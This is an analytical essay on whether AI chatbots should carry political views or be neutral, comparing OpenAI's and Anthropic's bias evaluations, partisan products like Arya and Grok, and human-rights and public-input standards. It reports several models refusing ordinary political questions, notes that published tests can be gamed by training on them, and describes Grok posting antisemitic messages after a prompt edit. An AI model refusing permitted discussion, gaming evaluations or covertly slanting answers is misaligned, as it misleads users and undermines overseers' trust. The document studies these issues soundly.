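The idea of democracy behind this argument comes from the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who calls it agonistic pluralism. She rejects the hope that reasonable citizens could reach a consensus acceptable to all through discussion. She argues that any such consensus reflects who had the power to set its terms and leaves some people out. Conflict is therefore permanent, in her view, and democracy's task is to turn enemies, who try to destroy each other, into adversaries, who try to win but accept each other's right to fight. Adversaries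 share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what those words require. Mouffe warns that when parties converge on a centre and present their position as simply rational, the people left out may turn to movements that treat opponents as enemies.

When a chatbot calmly surveys the arguments for and against the Swedish proposal to require health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, somebody has already decided which positions deserve a hearing and that the matter calls for calm weighing. The survey seems neutral, but a person who thinks the duty is monstrous might dispute both decisions.

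Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, apply Mouffe's theory to language models. They compared how 19 models described 3,991 political figures, but declined to say which models were biased because that would require a neutral point to measure from. They write that the variety they found would be healthy by Mouffe's standard. They want people to consider a model's ideology when choosing one, alongside its cost and accuracy. They think laws requiring neutrality would be open to political abuse, and suggest that regulators instead require companies to disclose design choices that affect ideology and prevent a few models from dominating the market. Companies would therefore have to do more than under the newspaper comparison, since Tornillo doesn't require an owner to disclose the paper's line.

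Barthold gives an example of what customers might gain. Parents who teach their children at home could use an AI tutor for mathematics, chemistry, Augustine, Aquinas and Dante. Those parents would buy the product for its slant, and a tutor that balanced Aquinas against his critics in every lesson would serve them worse.

Mouffe's theory gives less support to a market of partisan chatbots than it first appears to. The adversaries in her theory confront each other, whereas someone who consults only a conservative chatbot may never meet the best case for socialism. Brookings similarly objects that building conservative alternatives to supposedly "woke" models will further polarise people who already get their information from separate sources. Mouffe also had in mind political movements, which people can join and lead, while the range of chatbots depends on who can pay to build or license one.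 That range may be narrow, since Americans of both parties often saw the same leftward slant across companies in the survey that Stanford summarised. A defender of political chatbots could reply that this slant is a reason to build more chatbots with conservative views.

### Declared politics, in Arya and Truth Search

Defenders say that a user who knows a chatbot's politics can take them into account, as a reader can with a newspaper known to be conservative. They conclude that a company that admits its politics does less harm than one that claims to have none.

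Gab's Arya comes close to this approach, as does Truth Search from Truth Social, the platform owned by President Trump's media company. Gab appears to have put its politics into Arya by fine-tuning the model itself, while Truth Social seems to have changed only the sources that Truth Search uses.

A declared slant helps users only if the declaration is accurate. Truth Search's answers leaned left in the Brookings quizzes, so a user who adjusted for a conservative slant would have corrected in the wrong direction. The links beneath its answers were also a poor guide. When asked about public funding for broadcasters, it cited one article on public broadcasting and others on subjects such as Trump at the United Nations and the Chinese Communist Party. Arya's label fits better, since Arya gave conservative answers to nearly every quiz question, although the Washington Post's test suggested the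 opposite.

xAI claims an editor's rights without declaring an editorial line. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the document that opened the Colorado case, describes Grok as answering only to "evidence and reason", without ideological bias. A newspaper that calls itself objective keeps its legal rights, so there is no contradiction here, but users learn nothing from the description that would help them discount a slant. xAI has also gone to court against a California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, as Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, describes. Companies may have good commercial reasons to keep such details secret. A company that does so still can't rely much on the argument from candour.

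That argument also works better for a company's stated values than for its owner's private opinions. In July 2025, when a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. Brookings reports that a new version named low fertility the next day. A user who had read xAI's commitment to evidence and reason could not have predicted that change.

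This difference may well not matter in law. Barthold says a newspaper editor might run a piece because of a gut feeling, an advertiser's pressure or the toss of a coin, and he does not want judges asking which it was. But he also distinguishes having the right to speak from speaking well. In 1995 the Supreme Court let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a gay group. Barthold thinks they were quite possibly bigots, but says the First Amendment "does not require virtue".

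A person can consistently believe that no government should stop Gab from building Arya and that Gab wrongs its users if Arya misleads them. A company's legal right to build its politics into a chatbot therefore doesn't show that doing so is morally acceptable. Defenders usually add that users know what they are getting and can leave.

### The power to change the answers at will

The philosopher Nicholas Kreuder doubts that this is enough. In *Grok, Is This True?* (2025), he imagines a student whose rich uncle pays for medical school. The uncle is vengeful and has unpredictable tastes. He may never withdraw the money, but the student has to live knowing that he could. Kreuder says that the student lacks republican freedom, the freedom of someone whose prospects do not depend on another person's preferences.

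Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives the best-known modern account of this freedom. For Pettit, one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to consider the other's interests. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave is still unfree because the master could give one tomorrow. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, including deceptively shaping someone's beliefs, so a company that secretly rewrote its chatbot's answers to mislead people would be interfering with them.

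Kreuder applies the idea to the events of July 2025, when xAI added a few lines to Grok's system prompt and Grok was posting antisemitic messages within days. He argues that if such a small edit can change so much, people who ask Grok to check claims on X depend on whoever can make the edit. Musk blamed users for manipulating the chatbot, and others have offered different explanations. Kreuder's argument doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because it requires only that the company has the power to change Grok's answers, whether or not it used that power that week. He adds that a company can alter a chatbot between one question and the next, unlike a book, whose text stays as it was when the reader bought it.

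xAI describes the same danger in its own lawsuit. Whoever owns the dominant models, the complaint warns, can "quietly alter what counts as 'truth'". The company's answer is that Grok seeks objective truth. On Pettit's account that answer misses the point, because a kind master could also promise to stay kind.

Kreuder's case is weakest on dependence. He cites an MIT study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker neural connectivity and remembered less of what they had written. This is some evidence that the tools make people think less, but it does not show that people can't check a political claim elsewhere. The student in the example has no other source of money, but most people have sources of information besides Grok.

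Defenders base their reply on that difference. If a second relative offered to pay the fees, the uncle would lose most of his hold over the student. Likewise, Musk has little hold over a user who can switch to Claude or Gemini. This reply is a good one under certain market conditions.

For competition to work, users, or somebody acting for them, have to notice when a chatbot's politics change. Newspaper buyers all get the same page, which a rival can quote, but a chatbot answers in private, and one user can't easily tell that yesterday's answer was different. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, so outsiders could read the new lines in July 2025, but a change made by fine-tuning leaves no such public text. Companies' openness about their methods therefore matters even to people who think competition will solve the problem.

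The alternatives must also be under separate control. Someone who moves from Perplexity to Truth Search gets a new list of sources but still depends on Perplexity. If only a few companies can train good models, having many brands might offer little protection, which is one reason to take Buyl and colleagues' concern about monopolies seriously.

Leaving also has to be easy, and it has to be an option for everyone the chatbot affects. It can be hard for a user who has months of stored conversations with one product, or whose employer chose it. People who read X see Grok's replies in other people's arguments whether they want to or not. A voter who stops using Grok is still governed by whoever wins an election in which other people relied on it.

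Finally, the owner has to care about losing customers. A rich owner with political aims might accept the loss, as newspaper owners sometimes have. Brookings notes that users tend to prefer models that share their beliefs, so competition could lead even owners who do care to build chatbots that flatter their users. Those users would be less subject to an owner's whims but no better informed.

Defenders can also ask who would control a chatbot's politics if the company did not. Barthold asks progressives to imagine Donald Trump controlling AI outputs, and conservatives to imagine the government requiring images like Gemini's. Leaving a chatbot is also much easier than leaving a country. Pettit would answer that power stops being domination when the people subject to it control it, as citizens can to some degree through elections and courts. Grok's users have no vote in what xAI does, so their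 protection depends almost entirely on being able to leave.

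## The view that a chatbot should be neutral whoever owns it

People who hold this view argue that a chatbot's job is more like a librarian's or a civil servant's than a newspaper columnist's, whose readers expect an opinion. A librarian serves whoever walks in, and a civil servant has to brief ministers of any party, so most people would object if either used the job to win votes for one side. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok also each serve people of every party with a single product. On this view, their makers have a duty like the librarian's, whether the owner is Elon Musk or a charity.

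A chatbot's duty to be neutral is stronger because people usually talk to it alone. An opponent can reply to a politician who speaks in public, but a chatbot's user hears the other side only if the chatbot supplies it. Many users also expect a chatbot to be impartial, so they have no reason to allow for a slant. People on X call on Grok to settle their arguments, and OpenAI wrote in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that ChatGPT works as a tool for learning only if people trust it to be objective.

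Stray (2025), a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, thinks it is not enough to let people pick a partisan chatbot that suits them. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, he argues that no designer can work out the right stance on every issue in every country, so a widely used chatbot needs a sensible default for disputes nobody foresaw. One of his examples is Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory that Armenia and Azerbaijan have fought over. When a researcher asked language models which country it belongs to, the answer depended on whether she asked in Armenian or Azerbaijani. Buyl and colleagues used Chantal Mouffe's theory to support a variety of slanted models, but Stray concludes from it that a single chatbot should give all political opponents a fair hearing.

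The argument applies best to general-purpose products, because parents who buy a Catholic tutor for their children have asked for a slant. The companies go further and let business customers change the default. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a developer tells the model to oppose affirmative action, a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, and the approved answer is no. OpenAI admits that this user may not know about the instruction. Anthropic likewise exempts developers who use its API from its standards on even-handedness. Yet someone who trusts a chatbot to be impartial is just as exposed to a developer's slant as to the owner's.

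It is less clear that users want neutrality. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that more users trust a model when researchers have prompted it to be neutral. But *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their own views. Both findings may be right, since people can prefer a model that agrees with them without trusting it more.

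### Five definitions applied to the minimum wage

Supporters of neutrality disagree about what it requires. Suppose a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage.

One definition of neutrality is equal treatment of mirrored requests. If one user wants an essay in favour of raising the minimum wage and another wants an essay against it, the two essays should be equally thorough and well supported. Fisher and colleagues call a broader version of this "uniform neutrality" and write it as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L). The model M should give roughly the same answer to a request x whether the user's details are K or L, so people in conservative and liberal states would read the same thing about the minimum wage. But a model whose answers all favour a rise would also meet this definition, and Fisher and colleagues accept that uniform answers can still be biased.

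A chatbot could also present all reasonable views. Its answer would then cover people who want a large rise in the minimum wage, a small one, different rates for different regions or no change. Someone would have to decide whether to include those who want no minimum wage at all. Fisher and colleagues take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who left the word "reasonable" vague on purpose. They also warn that a full list may overwhelm the reader.

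Stray would let the two sides judge the answer. Researchers would show it to supporters and opponents of a rise and ask each person whether it fairly includes their view, among others. He calls his standard "maximum equal approval". Suppose that 80% of supporters but only 30% of opponents approve of answer A, while 55% of each side approve of answer B and 20% of each approve of answer C. Under this standard, the chatbot should give answer B. Stray models this on Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy, under which editors aim for a text that all the main parties to a dispute would accept as a fair account of their views.

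Stray states his rule in two ways that can conflict. In one version, the same percentage of each side must approve. In the other, the best answer is the one with the highest level of approval that every side reaches. If 70% of supporters and 60% of opponents approved of an answer D, the first version would select B, although D pleases more people on both sides. The second version is more sensible, because equal approval in itself benefits nobody. Companies could not survey people about every answer, so Stray suggests training a model to predict what each side would say. He expects low approval on the most bitterly disputed subjects, perhaps 20% from each side, because partisans tend to see even careful coverage as biased against them.

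A chatbot could also decline to give opinions. Since early 2024 Anthropic has trained Claude on a list of character traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. This rules out telling a user that the minimum wage should be raised, but permits almost anything else, including refusing to discuss it. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids that kind of refusal, on the grounds that avoiding a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo". Fisher and colleagues add that a bare fact can have the same effect. If the chatbot stated only the current minimum wage, some users would take it as approval of the figure.

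It is easy to confuse a chatbot's refusal to take a side with a refusal to discuss the issue. When Brookings gave chatbots political quizzes, Gemini repeatedly declined to answer, saying that an AI has no political beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined far more often than the previous version. Either might still have explained the arguments over the minimum wage in detail if a user had asked.

Finally, some people put accuracy first, whichever side it helps. The chatbot would report what economists have found about jobs, pay and prices, and how confident they are. If the findings favoured supporters of a rise, so would the answer. This works only for the factual part of the question, because no study can determine how many job losses are acceptable in return for better pay.

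These standards conflict most sharply when one side is wrong about a fact. If research had clearly shown that a small rise would eliminate almost no jobs, but most opponents believed it would eliminate many, a chatbot that put accuracy first would state the finding near the top of its answer. One that treated mirrored requests equally would write an opponent's essay as forcefully as a supporter's, even if the opponent's essay depended on the mistake. Under Stray's rule, the result would depend on whether opponents could feel fairly represented by an answer that called their main argument false, and many probably could not.

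OpenAI's rule on objectivity combines several of the definitions. Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, the model should answer factual questions from the best evidence. On moral questions such as euthanasia, it should give context without taking a stance, though it should say plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong. On disputed subjects, it should give the strongest arguments for each position and allocate attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". OpenAI's sample answer on taxing the wealthy has a paragraph of benefits, a paragraph of drawbacks and no verdict, and an answer on the minimum wage would probably look similar. The rule is unclear about popular views with weak evidence, because OpenAI does not say whether acceptance or evidence should count for more.

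OpenAI has since revised the document, clarifying in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. On October 29, 2026, it reorganised the whole text around five values, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Neutrality is not one of the five, although honesty and human agency could both support it.

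### OpenAI's evaluation

In January 2025 OpenAI removed a line about models being "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper. A spokesperson told reporters the change was meant to "streamline" the text, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025). That October the company said ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction and published a way to measure such bias.

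OpenAI's researchers chose 100 topics from US party platforms and cultural disputes and wrote five questions on each, for a total of about 500. One question was neutral, two had a mild liberal or conservative slant, and two were emotionally charged. On immigration, the charged liberal question complained of "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one said that the country was being invaded. GPT-5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, then graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

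- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political viewpoint
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when the user had not asked for a one-sided answer
- refusing a political question without a good reason

Scores ran from 0 to 1, with 1 the most biased. The worst results for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced more, and the liberal ones had a stronger effect than the conservative ones. When the models showed bias, they mostly stated opinions as their own, covered one side or amplified the user's language.

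This score does not show which side the model favours. A model that always erred to the left would get the same score as one that erred equally in both directions. The larger effect of liberal questions is also hard to interpret, because the charged questions differ in more than their politics. For example, one complains that children are dying at the border, while another calls for sending in the military. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objects that OpenAI never defines bias and instead polices the model's behaviour. That is slightly unfair, since the five kinds of bias amount to a working definition. But three of them concern the model's manner towards the user or its claims to have opinions, and a model could avoid all three while still choosing its facts selectively.

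OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show any sign of political bias. That figure covers all answers, including recipes and computer code, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. It could be up to 1% if one answer in a hundred concerned politics, or up to 10% if only one in a thousand did. OpenAI acknowledges that the figure is low partly because users rarely ask slanted questions.

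Brookings complains that OpenAI provided no way to reproduce the test and little detail about how it wrote the questions. The evaluation also left out answers that draw on web search, where the choice of sources can slant the answer.

Of the models tested, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and both GPT-5 models from ChatGPT in February 2026 and scheduled o3's removal for that August. In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reported newer scores for how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec as a whole. It used 596 prompts, again with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Political objectivity is a small part of what the prompts cover, so the scores are at best weak evidence that it has held steady.

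### Anthropic's paired requests

Anthropic published its own test in November 2025, while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) noted. The company therefore stood to gain from a good score with the federal government as well as with customers.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) directly applies the mirrored-request definition. The researchers wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair representing opposed political perspectives. The tasks included persuasive essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence. For example, one request might be to argue for raising the minimum wage and the other to argue against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses. A model counted as even-handed if it helped equally well with both requests, so three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would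 earn a low score. The grader also recorded refusals and whether the answers acknowledged opposing views.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. Anthropic treats these four as roughly equal. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 66%. Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9%, while Grok 4 almost never refused. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, compared with 35% for Sonnet 4.5, 34% for Grok 4 and 31% for Llama 4.

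Anthropic had recently updated Claude's public system prompt to tell the model to be even-handed, in much the way the test measures it. The company tested Claude with that prompt but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any system prompt. That difference may account for some of Claude's lead over GPT-5, though Gemini ranked first without a system prompt.

The test is also in some tension with Claude's training. Another trait on Anthropic's list is not generating "rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views", yet the test counts declining to write a persuasive political essay as a failure. Reconciling the two requires reading "unduly" narrowly enough to permit such essays.

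Anthropic tried other graders because a company that uses its own model as the judge invites suspicion. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 about the even-handedness of individual pairs of responses 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked.

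Graders can agree and still be wrong, because they may share a slant. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, checked this with three sample responses and three graders (Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). On a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left), the graders gave the left-leaning response an average of 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5. They agreed closely that the balanced response was somewhat left of centre. The study used only one balanced response, however, and that text may really have leaned left. If it did not, companies that train models to satisfy such graders could give those models a slant that the companies' own tests fail to detect.

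Khetan and Khetan also found that models took stronger stances when they had to act through a political scenario in several stages than when they answered one direct question. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average strength was 4.47 in the scenarios and 3.08 for the direct question. Anthropic acknowledges that its own test covers only single replies and mostly American politics.

Brookings wrote that neither company had been open enough for outsiders to know how it developed its test, whether a developer could game it, or whether anyone external had audited it. The complaint about how the tests were developed applies more to OpenAI, since Anthropic released its requests and grading instructions. But publishing them makes the test easier to game, because a developer can train a model on those requests. Scores also depend heavily on the method. Claude Opus 4.7 did far worse on the consistency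 measures in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* than its predecessors did on Anthropic's test.

### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no chatbot could be completely neutral under any of these definitions. Neutrality depends on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone accepts. The middle of the political spectrum is not neutral, because moderate policies, such as a small rise in the minimum wage, also have supporters and opponents. Staying silent helps whichever side is already ahead. Even if a company achieved neutrality, nobody could confirm it, because the political effects of an answer are uncertain and outsiders cannot know the company's intentions.

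They also give technical reasons. People with opinions write the training text and rank the answers. Language models also choose words partly by chance, so a model that is balanced on average may still give a particular user a slanted reply.

The technical reasons show that neutrality is difficult, and companies can reduce such errors without eliminating them. The philosophical reasons are more serious, but they mostly refute the claim that AI systems can be free of values, which careful supporters of neutrality do not make. Stray, for example, agrees that they cannot and should not be. For him, neutrality concerns how a system treats people whose values conflict, and he openly bases it on equal respect for them. Someone who rejects equal respect will not find a chatbot built on it neutral. This is a real limit, but it falls well short of making neutrality impossible.

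Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Four apply to single answers: refusing, avoiding the question, presenting all reasonable views, and labelling a biased answer as biased. Three apply to a whole product: treating all users the same, mirroring each user's politics, and publishing an account of its biases. The last is a market of products with many different biases, which is similar to what defenders of partisan chatbots want.

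Raz's point is a good reply to the claim that perfect neutrality is unattainable. An essay that gives only the case for a higher minimum wage is less neutral than one that gives both cases, and people can see this without knowing what perfect neutrality would look like. But the methods can conflict, because a product cannot both treat all users the same and mirror each one's politics. OpenAI's test counts amplifying a user's viewpoint as bias, while Fisher and colleagues list mirroring as an approximation of neutrality. A company's promise to be as neutral as possible therefore means very little unless the company says which definition it is using.

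### Balance and truth

Many people who accept this view still worry that balance will make chatbots less truthful. If a chatbot presents a weak claim as equal to a strong one, users may conclude that experts are divided when they are not. Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism". They also note that the quality of available information may differ between political viewpoints, so equal coverage can mean including worse material.

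Their own experiment may contain an example. They turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions of opinion that they thought a model should answer directly. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question another 16.7%. The exact figures deserve little weight, because these are old models and GPT-4o classified the answers, with human checkers agreeing only 75% of the time. But the gap between the models is large, which suggests that a model that tends to present several viewpoints can do so even on questions that the designers considered settled.

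OpenAI tries to prevent this by telling its models to avoid "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. Its example is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. Almost nobody disputes that they should, so the example doesn't help with difficult cases, where people disagree about whether a question is settled.

Stray discusses such cases in more detail. He would have a chatbot include the best arguments for a flat Earth when the user believes in one, in the hope that the arguments for a round Earth would prove more convincing. He would do the same if a policy debate came to depend on the question, but he would not have the chatbot hedge every mention of the Earth's shape. He also expects people who care about accuracy to withhold approval from sloppy answers, so the fairest answer will often be the most rigorous too.

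That expectation seems too hopeful when a false belief is part of a group's politics. If a user asks whether fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election, an accurate answer has to say that it did not. Many people who believe it did would deny that this answer represents them fairly, and the easiest way to win their approval would be to present the matter as open. Here a company has to choose between equal approval and truth, and it should choose truth. It can still describe accurately what the believers think and why.

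Training a model to be accurate may shift its politics. In 2024, Fulay and colleagues at MIT trained reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, to prefer true statements to false ones. These reward models tended to give higher scores to left-leaning political statements. People on the left might conclude that the truth favours them. The collections of true and false statements could also have contained unintended political patterns, or the left-leaning statements in the test could have sounded more like the true ones. The result concerns small models from an earlier period, but it shows why a company cannot assume that training for truth will leave political balance unchanged.

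xAI offers truth as an alternative to balance. It says that it wants Grok to be "maximally truth-seeking", and a system prompt that Khetan and Khetan quote lets Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". The US government asks for both qualities in the models it buys. OpenAI uses similar language, since its rule on objectivity comes under the heading "Seek the truth together", but it mostly tells the model to lay out the arguments and leave the conclusion to the user. A truth-seeking model has more licence to reach the conclusion itself.

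Neutrality is an attractive ideal for questions of fact. A user who asks whether fraud decided an election, or whether a past rise in the minimum wage reduced employment, is better served by a model that follows the evidence than by one that goes by how many people hold each view. The ideal also allows for unpopular answers, which a rule based on approval discourages.

Truth-seeking gives less protection against slant than it appears to, because a chatbot can mislead with true statements. An answer on the minimum wage could cite only studies that found job losses, describe each one correctly and still leave the user with a false picture. Stray makes this objection to objectivity in general, arguing that the facts alone do not determine which of them matter most. A truth-seeking model still needs some standard of fairness for choosing what to include, so truth-seeking cannot replace balance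 altogether.

Evidence alone also cannot settle many political questions. Whether misinformation is a bigger threat to Western civilisation than low fertility, for example, depends on what a person values in that civilisation, so a model's answer takes a side if it presents either one as the truth. Musk was not correcting a factual error when he called Grok's reply about the biggest threat idiotic.

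## The view that the standard should come from outside the company

OpenAI and Anthropic each chose a definition of neutrality, wrote a test for it and used its own models as graders. People who hold this view object to that arrangement even when the resulting standard is good. The companies partly agree. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) opens with "No single person or institution should define how an ideal AI should behave". The main alternative sources for the standard are international human rights law, the public and the individual user.

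### Human rights law

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty that most countries have ratified, gives everyone the right to hold opinions without interference and to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds. A government may restrict expression only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. The Oversight Board explains that the UN committee that interprets the treaty protects political speech especially strongly and considers laws against criticising the authorities incompatible with the treaty.

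The treaty binds governments, but the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, give companies a responsibility to respect the same rights. Courts can't enforce the principles directly. Under Principle 23, a company facing conflicting demands should look for ways to honour human rights anyway. Principle 19 covers harm that reaches people through a business relationship. The Board applies it to companies that sell their models to others, since a bank's chatbot may refuse some requests because the underlying model does, without the bank knowing.

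Suppose someone in Brisbane asks for a flyer criticising the king of Thailand. Thai law punishes such criticism, but that law conflicts with Article 19 and doesn't apply in Australia, so the model should write the flyer. If the user is in Bangkok, the company may have to obey Thai law or leave the country. It can still confine the restriction to Thailand and tell the user about it.

The Board found that models refuse more often to criticise repressive governments, and it asks AI companies for three main things. First, they should disclose government requests that affect a model's answers at any stage, from training to after release, and publish a policy on demands that violate human rights. Second, when a law or official pressure shapes an answer, they should tell the user which country and which restriction are responsible. Third, they should check training data, fine-tuning and safety tests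 for censorship that a model has copied without anyone intending it. The second request depends on the third, because a company can't explain a refusal to a user until it knows where the refusal came from.

The case for this standard is that no AI company's owner wrote it, it applies across borders, and people have already applied it to technology companies. The Board used it for years in rulings on Facebook posts, and Meta began telling users about government takedown requests after the Board recommended doing so.

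Disclosure is still hard to obtain. Asare-Kyei (2026), in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*, reports that the Board, of which she is a member, sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK. The Board asked whether they had sought users' prompts from AI companies or pressed the companies to produce or suppress particular answers. Fifteen agencies replied, but none supplied the information. Many said they had no such records or policy, which may mean they had made no requests. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding the information, and India's Election Commission cited trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI publish the number of government requests for users' conversations, but Asare-Kyei says there is almost no information about what the governments wanted.

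The Board also has no power over most of these companies. It can order Meta to restore a post but can only make recommendations about chatbots. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, describes the Board as trying to extend its influence beyond Meta.

A deeper difficulty is that human rights law mostly limits what governments may do to people's speech. A chatbot that always favours raising the minimum wage doesn't stop its users from reading or saying what they like. A chatbot that secretly manipulates people arguably interferes with their right to hold opinions, but Article 19 doesn't specify how much space a company should give each side, or whether the chatbot should offer a view at all. The Board's own report has the same gap. The Board found that some models readily said whether a leader deserved support while others usually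 declined, but it did not say which was right. It asked only that companies disclose any clear preference for or against particular governments. Human rights law is therefore a poor guide to how a chatbot should discuss the minimum wage, even though it is a good guide to the Thai flyer.

### Asking the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked Americans to write principles for a chatbot. The experiment used Anthropic's method of training a model on the principles in a constitution. The model first learns from answers revised to fit the principles. Later training favours answers based on the principles instead of on human ratings.

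A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because an earlier trial without that filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's short statements. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, including "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They cast 38,252 votes in total. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and suggestions that training could not carry out, which left 275 statements.

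Software then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The researchers gave each statement *s* a score for "group-aware consensus" by multiplying the estimated probabilities that a member of each group would agree with it:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

A statement would score 0.72 if 90% of group A and 80% of group B agreed with it, but 0.40 if everyone in group A and only 40% of group B did, so one group could not get a statement accepted alone. The researchers accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. That put the cut-off at 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

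The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. The models performed equally well in mathematics and language understanding. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

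The public's constitution did not noticeably move the model to the left or right. The model's answers to opinion surveys were two to three percentage points less similar to those of every political group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. The public had asked for something close to the neutrality that companies already promise, but with more willingness to state facts.

The selection rule may have contributed to that result. A rule that discards whatever the two groups disagree about will tend to keep "be unbiased" and drop any statement about what the model should say on abortion. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and they had no direct measure of whether it followed the principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle.

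OpenAI ran a larger exercise in 2025, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between five and 20 prompts. A model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

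The public only advised OpenAI, whose staff decided which of the resulting proposals to adopt. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the exercise, many participants wanted more tailored political content, but OpenAI declined because of the risk that it would be used to target individuals on a large scale. That was probably wise, since participants judged single answers and had little reason to think about mass persuasion.

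In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria that participants in that exercise had used. One prompt asked whether a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would help the US economy. Participants wanted evidence from real trials, arguments on both sides and a serious discussion of whether people would work less. They were less united on how to answer a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some wanted no moral commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted the answer to mention the drawbacks for women. A condensed version of the data keeps at most four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt. The researchers admit that this version often reflects "the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

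*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes a similar objection to Anthropic's experiment, calling it "a kind of rule by the majority". Multiplying the two groups' support reduces this problem, but it protects only groups that the software detects. The software would probably place a religious minority making up 3% of the sample in one of the two large groups, where its objections would barely lower a statement's score.

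One remedy is to write the minority's position into the model's constitution. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for models that a country builds for its own citizens, with Denmark as the example. A deliberative body would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would have a main text and one or more minority texts with equal standing. To qualify, a disagreement would have to survive informed discussion, belong to an identifiable group and concern values rather than facts. The claim that fraud decided the 2020 US election would not qualify, because it is a claim about facts. For a contested provision, the model might present every version, or use the main text by default and offer the others as alternatives.

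Beltoft and colleagues tested the process only in a simulation. The constitution stayed stable when half of the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, provided that three-quarters of the deliberative body acted in good faith. In real politics, a party that gained control of the appointments could easily violate that condition.

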